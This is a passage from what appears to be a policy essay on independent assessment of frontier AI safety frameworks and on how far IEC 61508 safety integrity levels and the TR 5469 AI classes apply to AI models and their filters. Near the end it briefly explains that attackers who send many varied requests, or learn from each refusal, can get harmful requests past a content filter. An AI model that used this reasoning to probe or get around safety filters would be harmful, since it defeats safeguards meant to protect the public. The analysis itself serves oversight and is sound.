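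Such a report would be useful in itself. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every commitment that needs a clearer definition, so that the developer can add one in the next version of the framework. They also suggest replacing phrases such as "may also solicit external expert input" with conditions that trigger a specific action.

Assessors can also show how much their conclusions depend on personal judgement. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing how often auditors agree. If two teams reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence, the criteria aren't ready to use, and a developer shouldn't be able to rely on the more favourable one.

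But assessors can't decide how much risk society should accept. They can judge whether a model has a certain ability and whether a filter blocks certain requests. Until a government sets a limit on the risk of biological attacks that an AI model makes possible, though, even an independent assessor's verdict that the remaining risk is "acceptable" would be the assessor's own opinion.

### How far the SIL concept applies to AI

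IEC 61508 was written for equipment whose behaviour engineers can specify, and its third edition treats AI cautiously. It uses three classes of AI technology from ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give the technology the properties it needs. For class III, they can't identify enough such methods.

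Under IEC's draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with extra requirements from the TS 22440 series. The draft scope doesn't include class III. A note allows the SIL concept to cover hardware that runs software of any class, so the computers in a data centre could in principle have a SIL even if the model running on them could not. The draft scope of Part 3, on software, mentions class III but doesn't make clear whether the standard applies to it. The TS 22440 series was also incomplete in April 2026, when ISO/IEC still listed the part with worked examples as a committee draft.

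A frontier model used to perform a safety function would probably fall in class III. Schuett gives good grounds for this interpretation. Dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably, developers have no reliable way to control a model's behaviour, and most tests show what a model does without showing why. A small classifier that only detects questions about weapons is easier to specify and test, and might qualify as class II.

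The classes have limited bearing on tier decisions because they are about AI that performs a safety function, and in a tier decision the frontier model is the hazard. They matter most for the filters around the model, since many of those filters are AI.

Filters also raise a difficulty largely unrelated to their class. A SIL treats failures as events with a certain probability, as with a valve on a pressure vessel, but people who want a weapon will look for a filter's weaknesses. If a filter lets through one harmful request in 1,000, its failure rate would be on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 for a shutdown valve. Someone who sends 1,000 different requests has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each has the same independent chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal would do better. The IEC draft requires engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard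 analysis, but refers them to other standards for most other security requirements.

So a developer shouldn't claim that its safeguards meet SIL 2 or SIL 3, and an assessor shouldn't accept such a claim. Independent assessment is still justified without those numbers, because it guards against mistakes of judgement whose probability nobody can calculate, such as a developer's mistake about its own model.
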